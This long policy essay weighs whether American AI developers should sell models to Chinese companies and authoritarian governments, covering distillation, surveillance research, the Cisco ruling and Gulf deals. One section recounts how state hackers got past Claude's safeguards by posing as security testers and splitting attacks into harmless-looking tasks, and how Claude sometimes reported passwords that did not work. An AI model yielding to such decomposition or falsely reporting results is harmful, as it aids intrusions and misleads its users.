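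Anthropic's counts are good evidence that distillation happened on a large scale, especially since OpenAI and Google described similar campaigns. Google's example was much smaller, at 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. But Anthropic is an interested party, and its counts measure how much the Chinese companies took, which may be a poor guide to how much their models improved. Just Security's article, which argues for sanctions on these companies, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the gain.

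Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went much further in a joint advisory in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

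The agencies infer the last point from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is weak evidence, because a company may put a lot of effort into something that helps it only a little. Some of the agencies' dates also seem inconsistent. They say DeepSeek did the distillation for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the source models, which came out in August and September 2025.

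They also write that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the June directive, Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total by 17 July, when Moonshot was promoting Kimi K3 at a conference in Shanghai. That may have been enough time for a late stage of training, but Moonshot probably built most of the model without Fable 5.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had described distillation more modestly in April. He wrote that the copies lacked the originals' full capabilities (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). He also doubted that the gains would last as American companies got better at detection (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

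China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. According to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she had not read the reports, but attributed China's progress largely to self-reliance in science and technology.

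The complaint about double standards is partly fair. The American agencies call distillation a legitimate technique, and American developers trained their models on text they took from the internet. But many Chinese developers publish their weights for others to build on, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models to develop competitors. In the reply Xinhua reported, the commerce ministry also didn't address the false accounts.

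Whether distillation is theft does not affect the lead, because a Chinese model improves by the same amount either way. The commerce ministry agrees that distillation helps models learn more efficiently.

The most useful evidence on the size of the effect comes from attempts to prevent distillation. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times, reports that Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. A single anonymous source said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, but gave no figure for their share of the delay. Z.ai had still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, so the safeguards may have delayed it by a month or two at most. Z.ai meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which it built on an older and much smaller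 model.

The same story reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses its computing power abroad. Moonshot is worried about the new American rule on remote access to chips, and refusing to sell Claude or GPT would not cause the same delay. If both accounts are right, Chinese developers depend more on foreign chips than on foreign models.

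A Chinese developer with an official account could distil a model more cheaply and reliably than a developer that depends on resellers, at least until the seller noticed. OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation. Refusing such customers makes distillation more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

### Help for a rival's engineers

A rival can also benefit without training on the model's answers. MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write, analyse and improve software for internal work, according to the agencies' advisory. An engineer at such a company might use the tool to find out why a training run crashed, or to make better use of scarce chips.

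The harm from such help depends on how much more capable the model is than those the buyer can already use. Suppose a Chinese developer's staff would get 15% more done with the best Chinese assistant and 20% more with an American one. In a year, they would do the equivalent of 13.8 months of unassisted work with the Chinese assistant and 14.4 months with the American one. The sale would therefore add 0.6 months of work, although the American assistant would add 2.4 months compared with having no assistant.

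That difference could grow quickly as AI does more of the research. If the Chinese assistant raised output by 60% and the American one by 100%, the American one would add 4.8 more months of work a year than the Chinese one. A developer that decides today that the risk is small should reassess it with each new model.

When engineers get more work done, their models don't improve by as much, because the engineers also need chips to test their ideas. Anthropic argues that finding better training methods takes a lot of computing power. If so, a Chinese developer short of chips would gain less from an American assistant than these figures suggest.

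Chinese models are nevertheless imperfect substitutes for American ones. Ant Group and ByteDance reportedly kept using Claude indirectly after Anthropic's ban, even though Chinese models were easy to get. Their staff must have thought Claude was worth the trouble. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have changed that since October, because it costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and comes close to it on some tests.

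### What the revenue buys, and the break-even point

Supporters of selling can point out that revenue helps the seller stay ahead. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert argues that the long-term contest between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue brings in further investment.

Suppose a developer that spends $30 billion a year on computing power could earn an extra $300 million a year from customers linked to a rival country. If it spent all of the extra revenue on computing power, it could buy 1% more. Both figures are assumptions, although the $300 million is of the same order as Anthropic's estimate of what its ownership rule would cost.

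Suppose also that its computing power would triple every year anyway, and that its models improve in step with its computing power. The extra 1% then puts the developer ahead of its own schedule by the time it would normally take to grow by 1%:

12 × ln(1.01) / ln(3) ≈ 0.11 months, or about three days.

The sale also helps the rival. Suppose access to the model would speed up the rival by one month if it had no alternative, but it could get 90% of that benefit elsewhere. The sale then speeds it up by only 0.1 months, also about three days, so the two effects nearly cancel out.

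The answer turns on the 90%. The table changes that figure and leaves the other assumptions alone.

| Share of the benefit available elsewhere | Rival gains | Seller gains | Change in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.3 days | 3.3 days | +3.0 days |
| 95% | 1.5 days | 3.3 days | +1.8 days |
| 90% | 3.0 days | 3.3 days | +0.3 days |
| 80% | 6.1 days | 3.3 days | −2.8 days |
| 50% | 15.2 days | 3.3 days | −11.9 days |
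| 0% | 30.4 days | 3.3 days | −27.1 days |

The break-even point is about 89%, but it depends on the other assumptions. If serving the customers used up half of the revenue, it would rise to about 95%. If access were worth three months to the rival, it would be 96%, and if access were worth a week, about 53%. The calculation also assumes that the seller is the leading developer. If the seller is in second place, three extra days of progress do not extend its country's lead.

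No source lists the share of a model's help that a customer could get elsewhere, and that share depends on what the customer wants. An accountant checking invoices can probably get nearly everything from a Chinese model. A programmer at a Chinese AI company might get most of it. Benchmark scores don't measure how much help a model gives, so although Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337 points are 92% of Fable 5.2's 368, we can't conclude that it provides 92% of the help.

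For distillation, the share from Chinese models is much lower. Moonshot already owns one of the best Chinese models and has little to learn from the others, so it needs answers from a stronger model. Its main alternatives to buying from the seller are other American developers and false accounts. A seller that believes its competitors are strict and its own safeguards work should therefore assume a figure well below 90% for a customer like Moonshot.

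The $300 million would come from many customers, most of whom don't build AI models. Suppose AI developers account for a tenth of the revenue but all of the help that reaches the rival. A seller that refused only them would keep $270 million, worth about three days of lead, without helping the rival. Under these assumptions, refusing only AI developers extends the lead more than selling to everyone, which adds a few hours, or refusing everyone, which adds nothing. But the seller must be able to tell the two groups apart, and the remaining customers must not pass on their access.

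Customers who are refused may also take their money to the rival. If $30 million of their spending went to a Chinese developer with a $3 billion budget for computing power, that developer could also buy 1% more computing power and might gain the same three days. Counting this gain would lower the break-even point from 89% to about 78%. The effect is probably smaller, because export controls limit how many advanced chips a Chinese developer can get with the extra money.

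### When one developer refuses and others sell

One company's refusal to sell does little to slow a rival that can buy a similar model elsewhere. Suppose two American developers have equally good models. A Chinese developer gains one month if both sell to it, 0.9 months if only one does, and 0.5 months if both refuse, because it can still use Chinese models and false accounts. The first refusal slows it by 0.1 months and the second by another 0.4. Neither company has much reason to refuse first, because most of the slowdown comes only when both refuse.

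A company that is alone in refusing to sell also loses money to its competitor. If Tencent's Singapore subsidiary moves its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI, American developers as a group earn about as much as before and Tencent gets nearly the same help, but Anthropic loses ground to OpenAI. An executive could fairly object that refusing only rewards the less cautious company.

One reply is that a company can set an example by refusing first, but the record so far is discouraging. Ten months after Anthropic announced its ownership rule in September 2025, OpenAI and Google were still selling to Chinese-owned companies in Singapore. A public refusal does at least show that a company can afford to give up the sales, which makes it harder for competitors to call a similar rule unworkable.

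The September advisory describes Chinese developers spreading requests across several American providers so that no single company sees the whole campaign. Requests that look like ordinary use to OpenAI and Google separately might look like distillation to someone who could see both sets. The agencies therefore recommend that model developers, cloud companies and resellers share what they find. Sharing evidence of false accounts is easier than agreeing on whom to refuse, because an agreement among competitors to turn away customers could break competition law.

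A government rule would remove the disadvantage of going first, since it would bind every American seller at once. But the industry disagrees about how restrictive such rules should be. The Business Times reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised concerns with regulators about Chinese open-weight models, while the heads of Microsoft and Nvidia had signed a letter supporting open models. A rule on hosted access also wouldn't cover downloadable American models. Chinese developers can already use the best of these, Amazon's Ergo, but it is 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's count, so the makers of Kimi could learn little from it.

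### What a lead is for

A lead of some months is useful mainly for what people can do with the time. Anthropic argues that governments in a close race would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A country that is ahead can also use part of its lead to make models safe, as Amodei told ChinaTalk.

Anthropic has already used a lead in this way. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws and build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic first offered the model only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months after the announcement, the researchers reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, also had strong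 abilities of this kind.

Five months was enough for defenders to find many flaws, but they also had to get the fixes to users. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A longer lead would have helped, as would faster updates.

A developer can also use its lead to slow down. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so it could improve security and alignment (the work of making a model behave as people intend). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

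The two figures are so far apart because Anthropic is only one of several leading developers, and OpenAI and Google can keep going while it waits. Its six-week delay was almost half of the 93-day lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Anthropic gave up that time mostly to other American companies. The delay reduced the American lead over China only slightly, and it gave everyone else very little extra time. To use a three-month lead for safety, the leading American developers would have to slow down together.

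In the break-even calculation, $300 million of sales also added roughly two or three days to the lead. But a seller gains those days by spending the revenue on computing power and reaching the next capability sooner, so any dangers arrive sooner too. A refusal that slows the rival by three days widens the lead by the same amount without bringing those dangers closer. Someone who wants a lead for military advantage can treat the two as equal, but someone who wants time for safety work should give more weight to the refusal and be prepared to refuse somewhat above the 89% break-even point.

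## What the government would do with the model, and the seller's responsibility

If police in Riyadh used Claude to identify the author of an anonymous post, the author could go to prison. That risk is the reason to refuse the police an account, since this use would not bring Saudi Arabia closer to building a frontier model. The strength of that reason depends on what governments do with such models, how much of it they could do without the sale, and how much of the blame falls on the seller.

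### How a model could serve repression

Police forces have long searched intercepted messages for forbidden words, and people have learned to avoid them. Chinese internet users wrote "May 35th" for 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen massacre, until censors blocked that too. A language model can often work out a new euphemism from the rest of the conversation. It can also translate slang and dialect, and summarize a year of a family's messages on one page.

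An official could also give a model phone records, travel bookings and social media posts and ask it who in a district is most likely to organise a protest. The model would return a ranked list with a reason beside each name. The reasons might sound convincing even where the evidence was poor, and a person listed by mistake would have little chance of finding out why.

Censors could use a model to catch posts that mock a ruling family without naming it, or to run an official chatbot that steers users away from certain subjects. Propagandists could use it to write comments that appear to come from a thousand different citizens.

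Amodei's larger fear is that AI could replace the people an autocrat depends on. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff for some 16 million citizens, about one for every 180. Much of their work was reading, listening and filing, which a model could do. That October, around 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the security forces let them pass. A government that needs fewer officials has fewer people who might hold back when faced with such a protest. But people would still have to make arrests and guard prisons, so a language model alone can't remove this check on the government. Replacing officials with AI remains a forecast, but there is already evidence of governments trying most of the other uses.

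### Facial recognition in China and abroad

The best measurements of AI's effect on repression concern facial recognition, an older technology than frontier models. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with about 28,000 contracts that police and other security agencies signed with facial recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture, the administrative level below a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter.

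It is harder to establish whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble. To deal with this, the economists used the weather, which police can't control. Rain, thunder and wind affect whether people gather on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China. In prefectures with one standard deviation more police facial recognition, weather that favours unrest had about a quarter less effect. Where the police had built up stocks of both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by half or more. Similar AI contracts with hospitals, schools and banks made no clear difference, which suggests that the police systems were responsible rather than general modernisation.

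This is reasonable evidence of a moderate effect, although the result passes only a fairly lenient test of statistical significance in two of the study's four main calculations. The economists also say they don't believe China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

They found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and that a larger share of those they hired were desk officers. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring what Amodei fears, though it concerns patrol officers and not the people who give or refuse orders. Suppliers also developed more software. Two years after its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more products (49%) than it otherwise would have, many of them for ordinary commercial customers.

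A companion study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 of the sales and the United States 215. Compared with its other high-technology exports, China's surveillance AI was 22 percentage points more likely to go to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such pattern. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest, and their elections tended to become less fair at the same time. The purchases may have contributed to that decline, or governments that were becoming more repressive may have both bought the technology and made elections less fair.

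American companies still sold to these governments. Among the world's 100 largest economies, the average autocracy or weak democracy made 8.5 purchases, including 2.2 from China and 0.8 from the United States. Nearly two-thirds came from other countries, so most buyers would still have had plenty of choice if American companies had refused to sell.

A language model does different work from a face-matching system, so nobody can infer the effect of GPT from these figures. They do make it likely that police facing unrest will want the technology and find it somewhat useful.

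### State users caught by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the fullest account of officials using a language model against their government's critics. It describes a person associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish regular reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The user's reports described 300 operators in one province and similar teams elsewhere. They listed more than 100 tactics, such as filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended, publishing a fake obituary of one dissident and posing as US immigration officials to frighten another.

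In October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators found the campaign's hashtag on several platforms, but hardly anyone had seen the posts, and the most popular video had four views.

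The newest report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes two groups of accounts that used ChatGPT from China through software that hid their location. One group, which probably belonged to a private company working for provincial governments, wrote comments blaming American data centres for high electricity bills. The other asked ChatGPT to design a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send warnings. ChatGPT gave 500 words of general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. The influence campaigns attracted almost no attention.

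OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) reports that the company banned accounts that used ChatGPT to plan surveillance and profile critics. OpenAI later wrote that Chinese government entities had asked for help drafting a proposal for an "early warning" system to track the travel of people whom officials had labelled as Uyghur-related and high-risk.

The propaganda results suggest that poor writing rarely limited these operations. A Russian network called Rybar had ChatGPT write seven posts at once, and different accounts on X published six of them. A post from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while a post from another account got 57. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably made the difference. A government that already controls television channels and popular accounts could therefore get more out of a model than these operators did.

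OpenAI has an interest in showing that it catches such people, and it can only report on those it catches. An official who runs a Chinese model on a ministry's own computers will never appear in its reports. The reports are good evidence that officials want this kind of help, but a poor measure of how much they get.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported the most advanced misuse by a state so far. Two months earlier, it had detected hackers using Claude Code against about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the hackers worked for the Chinese state, and said that they had succeeded in a small number of cases.

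The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a security company that was testing its clients' defences and splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude then explored the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

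Claude also sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results. They mostly used ordinary hacking tools that anyone can download. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too few technical details for others to check the story. Anthropic had little to gain from inventing a story in which its own product broke into government agencies, though the story also advertised how capable that product was.

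The campaign shows that state hackers thought Claude was worth the trouble of using false identities, even though they could have used a Chinese model openly. Anthropic did not serve China at the time, so the campaign is not evidence of what happens after a sale.

### What a refusal would deny a ministry

The harm that a refusal prevents depends on how much more the model can do than the ministry's best alternative. For many tasks, that alternative is a Chinese open-weight model running on the ministry's own computers. The reports from the Chinese "cyber special operations" mention experiments with two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

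Suppose an interior ministry has intercepted a million messages, and 1,000 of them discuss a planned protest. The ministry uses a model to flag those messages, and an official spends ten seconds judging each one it flags. The Chinese model finds 93% of the protest messages and wrongly flags 0.7% of the others, while the American model finds 95% and wrongly flags 0.5%.

| | Officials alone | Chinese model | American model |
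|---|---|---|---|
| Protest messages found | Up to 1,000 | 930 | 950 |
| Other messages flagged | Few | 6,993 | 4,995 |
| Officials' reading time | 2,778 hours | 22 hours | 16.5 hours |

The Chinese model saves the officials more than a year of work. If the American developer refuses to sell its model, they spend another five and a half hours and miss another 20 protest messages. These error rates are invented, and the gap could be wider in a language that Chinese developers have neglected. If the Chinese model found only 80% of the protest messages, the officials would miss 150 that the American model would have found. But a ministry that holds a model's weights can train it on its own intercepted messages, which might close the gap. The ministry may also prefer not to send its secrets to an American company.

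Twenty messages are 2% of what the American model would have found, but missing them might spare twenty people an interrogation. If the ministry read 100 million messages, 2,000 would go undetected at the same error rates. A weaker model also flags more people who had nothing to do with the protest, so refusing to sell could do harm if the police arrested everyone flagged without checking.

American models have a longer lead in finding unknown software flaws. In the British and American government tests of hacking skills, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored about 42% as high as the top American models. If success at finding flaws followed the same ratio, Kimi K3 would find about 42 for every 100 that a top American model found, and refusing to sell the American model would deny the ministry the other 58.

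The ministry might find those 58 flaws once open-weight models caught up, six or seven months later by Epoch AI's estimate. But software makers would be looking for them in the meantime. If they fixed half, the refusal would deny the ministry 29 flaws for good and delay its discovery of the other 29. Delay has no lasting benefit in the first task, because the ministry can store the messages and sort them when a better model arrives.

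An ordinary account wouldn't give the ministry all of this, because developers try to block requests for hacking. The greatest risk comes from selling the model's weights or a version with fewer safeguards. Besides a Chinese model, the ministry could also turn to commercial spyware. In 2016 Citizen Lab found that someone had tried to break into the iPhone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, with spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. The attack used three flaws that Apple didn't know about. A frontier model would help a government much more with searching for flaws in hundreds of programs than with getting into one activist's phone, for which it may be able to buy a finished product.

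A refusal therefore does the most good when it keeps a government from getting advanced hacking tools. If an interior ministry wants to sort messages, a refusal changes much less, so the argument for it has to depend largely on the seller's own responsibility.

### Doing harm, assisting it and profiting from it

An interior ministry might want a list of everyone who has mocked the king online. A developer directly causes harm if its own staff run the search and deliver the list. It knowingly assists if it sells the ministry an account while aware of this plan. It merely profits if, for example, it gives no help with the work but owns shares in a local cloud company that wins a police contract.

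Most people would blame the developer less in each successive case. A developer that assists repression is still seriously to blame, as is someone who lends a gun to a man who has said whom he will shoot. Profiting from repression without helping it is less wrong, though a company that invests in repression has a reason to want it to continue.

Hosting the model for the government makes the developer's assistance look more like doing harm. A camera manufacturer's part ends when it delivers the cameras, but the developer's own computers would process every message and produce every list, and the developer could stop them at any time. If it learned what the ministry was doing and continued, it could hardly claim that it had no control. A developer that hands over the weights does lose control, but it chose to give that up knowing who the buyer was.

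The seller's responsibility depends largely on what it knows. A ministry that wants to find the king's critics is unlikely to say so in a contract, and may ask for "public safety analysis" instead. If a secret police force uses such a phrase and the seller asks nothing further, the seller has chosen not to know, and its ignorance is little excuse. A seller is much less to blame if its customer was a hospital that secretly gave its account to the police, provided the seller acts when it finds out.

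The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, make similar distinctions. They aren't legally binding, but many large companies have accepted them. Under them, a company that causes or contributes to an abuse should stop and help repair the damage. If a business partner commits an abuse that is linked to the company's products but that the company didn't contribute to, the company should use its influence to prevent or reduce it. If it has no influence and can't gain any, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account any harm that ending it would do.

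The principles also ask companies to investigate before they sell, and to prioritize harms that are severe, widespread or impossible to undo. Imprisonment and torture clearly qualify. For a hospital in Riyadh, an ordinary contract and some monitoring may be enough. A sale to a telephone company that has to give its customers' data to the police needs much closer investigation. Developers should sell nothing to an office that exists to track critics, because its intended use of the model would be abusive.

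The duty to repair the damage is the hardest to apply. A prisoner will rarely find out that a model flagged his message, and the developer may have deleted its records under a privacy clause in the contract. A developer that can't offer a remedy afterwards has more reason to be careful before the sale.

### Yahoo and Google in China

In 2004 Shi Tao, a Chinese journalist, used his Yahoo email account to send a website in New York his notes on a government order about how to cover the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre. Yahoo's Chinese business gave the authorities information that helped them identify him, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison, of which he served more than eight. Yahoo said it had to obey Chinese law. At a hearing in 2007 Tom Lantos, a congressman and Holocaust survivor, told its executives that they were giants in technology and finance but pygmies in morality.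 Yahoo settled a lawsuit over the case a week later.

Yahoo got into this position by serving ordinary people and keeping their data where the Chinese police could demand it, though it had sold the police nothing. People tell chatbots about their health, their debts and their politics, often in more detail than they would in an email. A developer that refused to sell to the Saudi interior ministry but stored Saudi users' conversations in Riyadh could still end up helping the ministry.

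Google saw this danger in 2006, when it opened a censored search engine in China but kept its email service out of the country. It argued that limited search was better for Chinese users than none, and it told them when it had removed results. In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had attacked it and tried to read the email of human rights activists. It also said it would no longer censor its results. In March it redirected Chinese users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong, which the Chinese government could block.

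After Google left, its Chinese competitor Baidu took most of its users and went on censoring. Still, Google had stopped taking part in the censorship and had shown that a large company could give up a market over such an issue. But in 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google was secretly building a new censored search app for China, a project called Dragonfly. A prototype linked searches to users' phone numbers, so it could have helped the police as well as the censors. Many employees protested, and in 2019 a Google executive told the Senate that the company had ended the project.

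### "Someone else would sell anyway"

Sellers often defend a sale by saying that the customer would otherwise buy from a competitor. Baidu's success after 2010 shows that this can be true. It is also nearly true of sorting messages in the example above, and much less true of finding software flaws. A seller should therefore have to name the alternative and estimate how well it would do the task. If the only alternative is another American developer that uses the same excuse, the customer has an alternative only because both companies are willing to sell.

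Even if another company would supply the model anyway, that doesn't fully excuse the seller. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice. George, an unemployed chemist, is offered a job developing chemical weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take it and work faster. Someone who cares only about consequences would tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignores each person's special responsibility for their own actions. A company can likewise have good reason not to help imprison a journalist, even if its refusal wouldn't save him.

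George's case does contain the best argument for selling, which is that the replacement might be worse. OpenAI could monitor a ministry's account and close it, while nobody outside the ministry can monitor a downloaded copy of DeepSeek. The public knows about the "cyber special operations" only because one of their staff used ChatGPT. But that user presumably didn't expect anyone to look, whereas a ministry that signed a contract would know about the monitoring and would probably negotiate limits on it or keep its worst work on its own computers. The argument for selling is more convincing for ordinary state offices than for the secret police.

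Earlier sales can also change what alternatives exist. According to the lawsuit against the American company Cisco, Chinese engineers in 2001 lacked the skills to build the internet surveillance system the Communist Party wanted, so it turned to American firms. An Associated Press investigation found that American technology companies had, to a large degree, designed and built China's surveillance state (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*). By 2021 China was the world's largest exporter of surveillance AI. Its own companies and police contracts account for much of that, but sellers who now say that China can supply the technology should remember that American firms helped it start.

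### The Cisco ruling

Thirteen members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government banned in 1999, or their relatives, sued Cisco in 2011.

The plaintiffs in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) alleged that Cisco had helped the Chinese authorities find, arrest and torture Falun Gong believers. According to the U.S. Supreme Court dissent's account of their claims, Cisco competed for contracts on a surveillance system called the Golden Shield and promised to adapt it to the campaign against Falun Gong. The plaintiffs claimed that Cisco engineers in California then built tools that identified individual believers from their internet use, and that officials used the information in sessions where they tortured people into giving up their faith.

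No court has established whether this is true. Cisco denies it, and the judges had to assume the allegations were correct to decide whether the case could go ahead. The public evidence includes a 2008 Cisco presentation, reviewed by the Associated Press, which said the company's products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web.

On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the suit. The plaintiffs had relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over violations of international law. By six votes to three, the justices held that courts may not create new grounds for suing under it, because that power belongs to Congress and such cases interfere with foreign policy. The ruling did not affect suits over three offences familiar to eighteenth-century lawyers, including piracy. By eight votes to one, the justices also held that the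 Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 doesn't cover people who only aid torture.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group that had urged this result, welcomed the end of what it saw as activists' attempt to make American companies pay for other people's alleged abuses. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* objects that the decision prevents any effective examination of such claims under federal law. That fairly describes what the victims have lost, but the ruling didn't make the sales lawful. Export controls and sanctions still apply, and Congress could create a right to sue.

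If police use a developer's model to find a foreign dissident, the dissident can no longer sue the developer under either statute for assisting them. Few plaintiffs won such cases, but many obtained large settlements, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted. The suit that Yahoo settled in 2007 relied on the same two statutes. Without the threat of such suits, sellers have less financial reason to ask what a ministry intends to do with a model.

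The facts alleged against Cisco are still a useful guide to when a seller becomes more responsible for abuse. A company that sells a ministry the same standard product it sells everyone else can plausibly say that it didn't intend the abuse. That defence fails if its engineers write instructions for a model to recognise religious believers, or train it on police files. Large AI contracts often include custom engineering, so a developer should review its engineers' work as well as its sales contracts.

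Courts elsewhere may also take a stricter view. In 2021 French judges placed executives of Amesys under formal investigation for complicity in torture over the company's sale of internet surveillance equipment to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya. An American developer with an office in Paris can't rely on the Cisco ruling in a French court.

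## The case for selling, and the Gulf agreements

A developer that refuses to serve the Saudi police still has to decide whether to serve Saudi hospitals, schools and banks, and refusing them has drawbacks too. People who favour selling to authoritarian countries make four main arguments. Citizens gain from better medicine, education and growth. Governments that depend on American AI are easier for Washington to influence. Buyers that American companies turn away will go to Chinese ones. And countries that trade with each other have less reason to steal, race or fight. The Gulf is a good place to test these claims, because American developers have signed large agreements there since 2025.

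### What ordinary people gain

Even Amodei, who wants to keep powerful AI from the Chinese state, favours selling to customers in the Gulf. WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* made public his July 2025 message to Anthropic's staff, in which he called serving the region commercially "pure positive", as long as Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its usage policy. He expected benefits for health and economic development.

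The size of the benefit depends on what people could use instead. Suppose a hospital group in Riyadh writes 500 prescriptions a year that contain a dangerous mistake. An American model would catch 450 of them, and a free Chinese model would catch 430. The American model prevents 450 mistakes if the hospitals would otherwise use no model, but only 20 if they would otherwise use the Chinese one.

If Chinese models are close substitutes, refusing to sell does little to hinder the police and little harm to patients. Sellers are therefore inconsistent when, as sometimes happens, they argue that refusing the police is pointless because a Chinese model is nearly as good, but take credit for all 450 mistakes avoided at the hospital. Avoiding twenty mistakes a year is still a good reason to serve a hospital that poses almost no risk, but it doesn't justify serving an interior ministry, since patients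 gain nothing from the ministry's account.

### Patel and Amodei on engagement with China

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why the US and China shouldn't both have a "country of geniuses in a data center", Amodei's phrase for powerful AI. Amodei answered that war would become more likely if AI favoured attackers or if each side thought its own AI would win. He also feared that an authoritarian government with powerful AI would be very difficult to displace. He expected AI to spread everywhere eventually, but he wanted democracies to be in a stronger position when countries negotiated the rules.

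Patel answered that people had historically judged it worthwhile to spread useful technology even to countries with authoritarian governments. In the 1970s and 1980s, for example, the US decided to engage with China, and Patel thought this had been the right call. More than a billion people became much wealthier, and isolation might not have made China democratic anyway, since North Korea is isolated and still a dictatorship. Patel added that a government may not need very good AI to stay in power, so North Korea might manage with a model far worse than everyone else's.

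Amodei replied that democracies could sell authoritarian countries the cures that AI discovers, but withhold chips, data centres and "the AI industry itself". Patel pointed out that withholding chips already deprives both Chinese people and Americans of some of the benefits of trade. Amodei said that powerful AI would make growth easy, while political freedom and a fair distribution of wealth would remain hard to achieve, so policy should focus on those.

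Patel is right about living standards. By the World Bank's count, close to 800 million people in China have escaped extreme poverty since the late 1970s. Foreign trade explains only part of this. Much of the early progress came from letting farmers sell their own crops, but the export factories that followed needed foreign customers and machinery. V-Dem still classifies China as a closed autocracy, however, so the case for engagement today should rest on what it did for people's incomes.

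The precedent also supports Amodei more than Patel suggested. In the 1980s, CoCom, the body through which Western governments coordinated export controls, relaxed its rules for China but kept limits on the most sensitive military technology. Patel and Amodei therefore disagree mainly about where frontier AI falls between ordinary goods, such as sewing machines, and sensitive ones, such as missile parts.

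Amodei's claim that growth will come easily is a less convincing reply. A boom in California won't help a patient in a poor Chinese province unless someone sells the results to the patient's hospital. He also didn't say how he would classify an ordinary chatbot account. Anthropic denies these accounts to every Chinese-controlled company, but he told his staff that selling them in the Gulf was harmless. He can defend that difference only on strategic grounds.

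### AI that protects citizens from their government

In the same conversation, Amodei raised the more ambitious possibility that developers could give everyone in an authoritarian country a personal AI model that defended them from surveillance, and that the government couldn't stop this without losing power. Such tools might even dissolve authoritarian government from within. He didn't know whether this would work but thought it was "worth a try".

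A personal model could rewrite an anonymous post so that the police couldn't recognise the author's style, warn a journalist that a message probably carried spyware, or explain to a migrant worker what an employment contract really says.

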